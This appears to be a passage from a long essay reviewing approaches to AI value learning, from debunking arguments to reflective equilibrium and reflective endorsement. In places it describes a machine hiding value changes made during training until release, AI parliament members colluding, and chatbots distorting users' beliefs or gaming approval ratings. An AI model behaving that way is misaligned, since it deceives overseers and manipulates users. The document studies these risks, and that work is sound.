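At first *p* is 0.8, and helping the neighbour is worth 4.2. A debunking argument then lowers *p* to 0.4, which reduces that value to 2.6. This is still more than the 2 for helping the strangers, so a machine that maximises expected value would go on favouring the neighbour, even though partiality is now probably a mistake by its own estimate. A machine that followed whichever theory it rated most probable would switch to the strangers. The calculation works only if a unit of value means the same in both theories, and Dale and Saad count comparing value across theories among the unsolved problems with this approach.

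Developers can't avoid the issue by letting people vote on a machine's values. Dale and Saad point out that debunking could affect who gets a vote. If someone's preferences came entirely from discredited beliefs about outsiders, there might be a case for leaving those preferences out. Conversely, people may want to exclude the preferences of digital minds only because their ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with such minds, in which case excluding them would look like prejudice. Even the idea of a fair vote may have spread because it helped groups cooperate.

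### When a machine meets the argument

Suppose developers have settled all this and trained a machine to share Frances's considered values. After its release, the machine reads an evolutionary debunking argument and concludes that it has no good reason to care about her town. Dale and Saad examine several ways to prevent this and find problems with each.

The developers could keep debunking arguments out of the training data, but the premises are scattered through writing on biology and philosophy, and a capable system would probably find or reconstruct them. It might also notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training the system to ignore debunking arguments is unlikely to work for long, for similar reasons, and training it to accept all of them would let anyone argue it out of any moral view.

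That leaves training it to accept good arguments and reject bad ones, which could go wrong in several ways:

- The machine might learn too broad a lesson. Having correctly dropped a prejudice because it came from tribal instincts, it might go on to drop the importance of friends and family.
- It might change its values during training and conceal this until its release, as a child with religious doubts may keep quiet until she leaves home.
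- It might look for arguments that would leave it with goals that are easier to achieve.
- It might apply the argument to itself. Its developers chose its values, and they are imperfect products of evolution who often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth.

Dale and Saad present these as possibilities and report no experiments. They doubt that current training methods would help much by themselves. A system that learns by imitating people, inferring their goals or collecting their ratings needs examples of good responses to debunking arguments, and experts disagree about what those are. Dale and Saad suggest training systems to ask a human before any high-stakes action.

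They would rather a machine change its values too little than too much. People can correct an outdated value later, but a powerful machine that wrongly abandons its concern for human life may leave nobody to correct it. This argument is persuasive about catastrophes, but less comforting for people who suffer under the values a machine starts with. A cautious machine built in Bert's town in the 1950s, for example, would have been slow to accept mixed marriages.

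The main proposal is a parliament of AI systems. Developers would create several systems with different outlooks, let them influence the world only by voting, and act on a proposal only when most or all of them agreed. Human overseers could replace or update the members. An argument that persuades a utilitarian may not persuade a defender of common-sense morality, so a dangerous argument should deadlock the parliament rather than lead to disaster.

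Dale and Saad sketch a test in which three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, form a parliament. Researchers would instruct each copy to adopt a different moral outlook, then show them all invented evidence that humans evolved the belief that early death is bad for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

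Its safety depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, and their errors are independent, all three will fall for it 0.1% of the time. If they always err together, the figure is 10%, and the second and third members add no protection. Shared errors are a concern because the language models that Huang and colleagues tested made almost identical choices. Instructing members to play a utilitarian or a traditionalist might create real differences or only superficial ones. Dale and Saad note that members might also collude or succumb to groupthink, and suggest having them reason separately.

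The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad concede that this assumption fails in combat or on a motorway. It would also fail in the school hall, where a parliament that couldn't agree on who should go first would hand out no blankets, and everyone would get colder.

### Defining human values by their evolution

Evolution could be used to define people's values, although debunkers treat it as a reason to doubt them. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on an online forum, proposes telling a value-learning machine that human values are the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes. These include a liking for flowers, parks and mild weather, along with honesty and fairness. Some adaptations serve the individual and might make a person want all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that allow groups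 to function, such as the intuition that most of that money belongs to someone else.

The essay makes no claim about moral truth, so the debunking argument does not undermine it. Its author wants both a target that machines can study scientifically and a theory of when human instincts go wrong. The essay accepts that evolved intuitions would leave much open. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they do not settle how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, so many reward functions would fit them. It also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible but untested stories.

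One of several objections readers raised in the comments was that human values conflict and some are dangerous. For example, a machine that acquired people's appetite for dominance would not be safe. The author answered that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, and agreed that a machine should not have every human drive. It should respect people's wish to survive, for instance, without adopting that wish itself.

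The same reader objected that evolved values are tribal and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The author replied that this was true on the savannah, but that the instinct to limit the tribe to a small group is maladaptive in a connected world with nuclear weapons, so it now makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. The reader pointed out that technologically advanced groups are still destroying one another.

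The essay's reply also changes the standard. The essay first defines human values by the adaptations people have, which presumably include tribal feeling. It then excludes tribal feeling by appealing to what would be adaptive now, a standard many people would reject. For example, a couple who use contraception have fewer descendants, but they aren't failing by their own values.

The essay's claim that it is a mistake to give moral weight to AI systems that people have built has a similar problem. According to the essay, people are inclined to do so because the only intelligent beings their ancestors met were other evolved creatures. Another reader answered that, by his intuitions, "a sentient being's suffering matters, full stop", and that he would not want to lose this intuition even if it were an error according to evolutionary theory. The essay's definition seems to support his view, at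 least if most people share his intuition.

For instincts that no longer suit people's circumstances, such as a craving for sugar, the essay falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One commenter concluded that the proposal extends approaches based on idealised values rather than replacing them. The author largely agreed, and admitted that calling it an alternative in the title was a simplification. Knowledge of evolution may help a machine guess what people care about, but choosing which of those concerns to act on requires a further normative assumption.

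### What the machine keeps

Frances's treatment of the farm workers may reflect limited attention rather than a value. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that because people have limited time and attention, they must trade off how many individuals they distinguish against how far they think through the consequences for each. In their model, anyone who groups several individuals together has to treat them all alike. Frances knows dozens of her neighbours by name and remembers who has a weak chest, but she may see the farm workers as a single group by the far door. Kanwal and colleagues warn that a machine that imitates human judgements may copy limits it doesn't share.

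The designers could check by giving Frances a list of everyone in the hall with their ages, health and time of arrival. If she then serves the farm workers in turn, she had only lost track of them. If she still leaves them until last, the designers have to decide what to do about this preference and her others. The table shows roughly what each approach would recommend.

| Approach | Her daughter first | Her town before the next valley | Farm workers last |
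|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her choices | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Global debunking | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Selective debunking of partiality | Keep only where it benefits people overall | Discard, with the same exception | Discard |
| Trust intuitions that had good training | Keep | Probably keep | Distrust |
| Constructivism | Keep if she would on reflection | Keep if she would on reflection | Discard if it clashes with her other values |
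| Define values by evolution | Keep | Discard if the whole species is her tribe | Discard if the whole species is her tribe |

Global debunking gives the machine no guidance, because it undermines all moral beliefs equally, including the belief that cold people should have blankets. Selective debunking does tell the machine clearly what to do, but Frances may feel that it has replaced her values with Singer's. Singer could answer that parents usually know best what their children need, so everyone may be better off if parents look after their own children first. Her daughter would then keep her place in the queue, but Frances would hardly recognise the reason as her own.

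When Frances sees the record of the night, she is ashamed of how long the farm workers waited. Most of these approaches would then agree with her about what to change. Karl, who handed out blankets at the next table, also served the farm workers last. When he sees his own record, he says this is right, because they aren't from here. Selective debunking would overrule him. Under constructivism, he is wrong only if he would give up this judgement in light of other things he cares about, and he might not. Whether he would could also depend on what he learns about the farm workers, and on whether he thinks it over alone, with his friends or with the farm workers.

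## Values people would endorse on reflection

Karl approved of his record as soon as he saw it, but that was at the end of a long night, and he might see it differently after a month of reading, thinking and talking to people. Many philosophers think that what a person would still endorse after this kind of reflection represents their values better than what they say today. A machine built on this view would have to predict the conclusions Karl would reach, or help him reach them.

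### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described the best-known procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises one or the other wherever they clash. When her judgements and principles agree, she has reached reflective equilibrium.

Frances tries this a week after the flood. She starts with three judgements: a shivering child should get a blanket before an adult who is merely uncomfortable, her own town comes before the next valley, and she should see to her daughter first. The first suggests the principle that blankets should go to whoever needs them most.

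This principle conflicts with her second judgement. The only reason she can find to favour her town is that she knows the people. If the flood had driven her into the next valley's hall, she would have resented being made to wait on those grounds, so she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

The principle also clashes with her third judgement, because her daughter was no colder than anyone else. Frances tries to give up this judgement too, but she remains convinced that a child should have somebody who puts her first, so this time she changes the principle. Blankets should now go to whoever needs them most, except that parents may look after their own children first. The new version also covers a case she had not considered, in which another volunteer wants to fetch a blanket for someone he knows. He may do so for his son, but not for his golf partner.

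Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, takes a similar example from Rawls. The principle that the majority should always get its way sounds plausible, but it would let a majority vote to suppress somebody's religion. People who are more confident in freedom of conscience than in majority rule will then limit majority rule.

Philosophers distinguish between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person finds principles that fit the judgements she already has, and smooths out a few irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar like the one Mikhail hoped to find. Karl is probably in narrow equilibrium already, since "look after your own first" fits all his choices about who got a blanket.

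Wide reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in detail, demands much more. Karl would have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about matters such as psychology, economics and what makes someone responsible for their choices. He would also have to be willing to revise anything, including his firmest convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that the full procedure covers every principle that might plausibly fit a person's judgements and every relevant argument, and that Rawls doubted anyone could complete it. In practice, then, somebody has to choose which arguments Karl hears.

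### Coherent prejudices

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that coherence proves nothing if the starting beliefs are bad. A detective novel can be coherent without being true, and someone who starts with prejudices and removes the contradictions between them may still be left with prejudices.

Defenders of the wide version reply that background theories can expose a bad starting point, provided they have support of their own. Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which stops a person from using the same judgements to support both a principle and the theory meant to back it up. For example, Karl might say that towns recover from floods only when neighbours help each other first. This adds to his case if he learned it from studies of past floods, but not if he believes it only because it would justify making the farm workers wait. If he does rely on studies, he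 also has to accept what other studies show, and they might find that towns recovered faster when the seasonal workers stayed.

But if Karl, like Bert, has no false belief and simply thinks outsiders matter less, no study of floods can contradict him. A moral theory might contradict him, but he would assess it partly by the same intuitions. Wide reflection gives him more chances to discover a mistake but doesn't guarantee that he will.

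The choice of starting points can also remove some of those chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint, confused attraction to equality and liberty. Because Rawls set aside hesitant judgements, his method would discard that attraction before the person could find a principle to support it. If Karl briefly felt uneasy when a farm worker's child asked him for a blanket, a learner that kept only his confident verdicts would discard the best sign that he might change his mind.

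### Reflection in the training of language models

Brophy argues that developers of language models already follow something like Rawls's procedure. They collect messy human judgements, filter them, formulate principles, test the model with difficult cases and repeat. But Brophy thinks constitutional AI lacks an essential part of reflective equilibrium, because the model changes its answers to fit the constitution while the constitution stays the same. In Frances's case, a process like this would have kept the original principle about need and sent her daughter to the back of the queue.

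A company can rewrite its constitution before it trains the next model, and Brophy wants developers to do this regularly. That would bring training closer to what Frances did, but somebody still has to decide when a bad verdict counts against a principle. In reflective equilibrium, the person whose values are at issue decides, and even an elegant principle affects her equilibrium only if it persuades her. Training can make a model's answers consistent with a document without bringing any person's judgements and principles into agreement.

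Language models might instead help people reflect by finding counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgements. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sees promise in this but warns that models may produce polished statements that seem to reconcile people who still disagree. For example, Karl and Frances could both sign a statement that "everyone deserves care, with sensitivity to local ties" and still hand out the blankets as they did before.

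### Idealised values

Other proposals skip the procedure and appeal to a person's idealised values, meaning what the person would want under improved conditions. According to ideal adviser theories, roughly, what is good for Karl is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want for Karl as he is. This can differ from what the informed Karl would want for himself. He would have no need to visit the farm workers' camp, because he would already know what he would find there, but he might well want the real Karl to go. Unlike an ideal observer, this adviser need not be impartial.

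*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to a very powerful AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that the AI work out people's volitions by estimating what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company.

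In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

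The AI would act on what people's volitions have in common. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says the AI should act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated selves would want the same things. This account recommends the plan only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated aim.

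Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to go badly, and proposed three measures of how far to trust them: spread (how unpredictable the result is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person today). He also thought the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a decent reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. If the results were too chaotic, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

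He was also wary of people who claim to know each other's volitions. He wrote that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' own good.

### Several idealised selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no single set of idealised values to find. Suppose Karl first reads a history of the town, in which passing traders cheated flood victims a century ago, and then spends a week working beside Inês, one of the farm workers. He likes her and decides she is an exception. If he had met Inês first, he might have read the same history as the story of a few bad traders. He has the same information either way but ends up with different values, and he may be equally content with either set.

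On the view Carlsmith examines, whatever Karl would value after idealisation is what is valuable for him, and there is no independent moral truth. We therefore can't choose between the orders by asking which is more likely to lead him to such a truth. The choice of procedure needs some other justification, and Carlsmith considers three.

One possibility is that some procedure is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, since it would prevent mistakes like Fred's choice of box. But it would not determine how Karl should weigh loyalty against fairness, just as it did not determine how much Joe should want the cream cake. A fully informed Karl would also need a mind so much larger than any human one that the real Karl might not understand what his informed self cared about, or why he should defer to it.

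Karl could instead use whatever procedure he already trusts. That respects his own standards, but he may be torn between talking it over with his friends and visiting the camp, and he may be wrong to trust his friends. Letting his views about reflection override his other values also needs a defence. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and wishes he didn't. Both are desires, and one does not obviously have more authority just because it is about the other, even though it seems natural to side with the wish.

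The remaining option is the procedure Karl would choose if he were idealised. This is circular, because he needs a procedure to find out what his idealised self would choose. It also rules out very little. If a process turned Karl into a fanatic, he would probably be grateful for it afterwards, so requiring his later approval would not exclude it.

The most hopeful reply is that different procedures might converge, so that Karl would reach much the same values whichever order he followed. Nobody knows whether they would. One of Carlsmith's readers objected to the idea that people should bet on convergence because they have nothing to lose if it fails. Someone with firm convictions could lose them through an arbitrary process.

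A more modest reply is that partial agreement is often enough. Karl's possible idealised selves may disagree about how long the farm workers should wait, but hardly any would want to burn the blankets. A machine could rule out what nearly all of a person's plausible idealised selves would reject, and leave the rest open. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about.

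Carlsmith accepts much of this, and treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person can trust or ignore. He thinks Karl has to decide at some point what kind of person to be, and that this decision partly creates his values. If so, a machine could not have learned those values from Karl beforehand, however well it understood him.

### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that plans like Yudkowsky's treat people as black boxes whose wants a machine must simulate. They would rather help people say what they care about and then ask which values are wiser.

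The study's 500 American participants were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how a chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what good the slogan protected, or what they had paid attention to when making a real choice themselves.

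GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when making such a choice. A chatbot following one participant's card might look for people in the girl's life with more wisdom and experience, while another participant's card might lead it to look for ways to let her decide without pressure. Such guidance is easier to apply than the words "tradition" and "freedom", and easier for both sides to respect. Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including people who had started with slogans.

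Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. For example, a person who used to give others a list of different viewpoints learns to help them put their own understanding into words. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers defined "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation.

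Where a majority agreed that a new value was wiser than the old one, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank also counts indirect support, so if some participants think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, D gains from both judgements.

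The researchers hoped this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The difference is encouraging, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 of those interviews (22%).

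The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% of participants felt that it represented them well. After seeing which neighbouring values others had judged wiser or less wise, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. This is evidence of endorsement, which few methods that learn from choices try to collect. However, the choice blindness experiments are a reason not to rely too heavily on people's approval.

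The stories are a more serious problem. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A stronger test would show some participants each story and others its reverse. If most people in both groups agreed that the character grew wiser, whether she moved from viewpoints to understanding or from understanding to viewpoints, their answers would reflect GPT-4's storytelling rather than their own values.

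### Finding a value or supplying one

The interviews raise a similar question about the cards. Suppose a participant says only that family matters, GPT-4 offers a card about seeing one's life through the eyes of someone older, and she says this is exactly what she meant. GPT-4 may have put into words a value she already held, or she may have had no definite view and adopted GPT-4's suggestion because it appealed to her.

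Her approval does not distinguish these cases, but her earlier behaviour might. If the card fits choices that she made before the interview and that GPT-4 had not seen, she probably already had the value. Researchers could also show a card emphasising independence from older relatives to other participants whose answers were equally vague. If they too said it was exactly what they meant, much of the content would be coming from the cards.

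People also discuss their values with chatbots outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. On one of their scales, conversations received the lowest rating if Claude helped users clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. Conversations were rated moderate if the user regularly asked Claude to settle what was right, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user systematically handed moral judgement over to Claude.

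Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude often judged people it knew only from the user's account, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users had nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. The rating model's scores were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still disagree a good deal.

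The scale measures how far users delegated their judgement, not whether their values changed. A user can ask for a verdict and then ignore it. The researchers looked separately for signs that users had made judgements untrue to their own values, and found none. They warn that this proves little, because their method could detect such a judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

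Other results from the study suggest that people often don't recognise when a chatbot has distorted their beliefs, values or actions. Some users sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". But most of those who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and acted on them, still held those beliefs. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings could therefore reward it for replacing people's judgement.

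### Judging influence by later endorsement

Any system that talks to people will influence them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should limit this influence rather than pretend to avoid it. They model a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to the system, and propose several limits on how the system may change them.

One limit is reflective endorsement. At the end of some period, the person looks back on everything that happened and judges it by the values they then have:

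dissatisfaction(what happened, judged by final values) ≤ ε

Here ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This allows for growth. For example, a student may hate a course in October but be grateful for it in June. A machine that acted on the student's complaints in October would have cancelled the course.

But the machine may have changed the values people now use to judge it. Suppose Karl minds a farm worker being cold 20% as much as he minds a neighbour being cold. Over a winter, one machine introduces him to Inês and her family, and the figure rises to 60%. If another machine instead shows him every theft by a farm worker that it can find, the figure falls to zero. Both machines pass the test of endorsement on reflection, because in the spring Karl is glad either that he got to know his neighbours on the farms or that somebody finally told him the truth about them.

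The second machine wouldn't have to intend to manipulate him, either. If developers reward a machine for people's later approval, it can earn the reward by serving those people well or, perhaps more easily, by making them easy to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran do not rely on endorsement alone. They also limit how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no machine at all. If Δ is the gap between the two on a given day, the rules are

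Δ ≤ δ on every day, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where δ is the largest gap allowed on any day and B is a budget for the whole period. If Karl would have stayed at 20% without a machine, the first machine opens a gap of 40 points and the second a gap of only 20. With δ set at 30, the rule forbids the introduction to Inês and permits the campaign against her. The budget has a further oddity. Because it adds up the gap every day, even a small change that lasts will eventually exceed it, whether the change was for better or worse.

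Another of their limits is that the machine must not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. The second machine would break this limit if it led Karl to believe that most farm workers steal, but not if it left his beliefs accurate and kept drawing his attention to the thefts until he stopped caring about the workers.

Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits depend on normative commitments, including the choice of baseline. They suggest, for instance, comparing a teaching machine with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences involve discrimination, as Karl's do.

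Asking Karl for permission in advance would not solve the problem, because in the autumn he might have refused to meet Inês and welcomed the news about thefts. Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty with a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who knows this still has to decide whether the book would corrupt her or show her something she had missed.

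Carlsmith also discusses testing a method of persuasion by asking whether it would have worked just as well for any conclusion. If so, the person's agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion suits them. The test has exceptions, because people would have come to love almost any town they grew up in, and few would call that love a mistake. Still, it would be useful to know whether the machine that turned Karl against the farm workers could just as easily have made him devoted to them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people like Karl to a campaign for or against the workers, but that would mean deliberately making some people more prejudiced.
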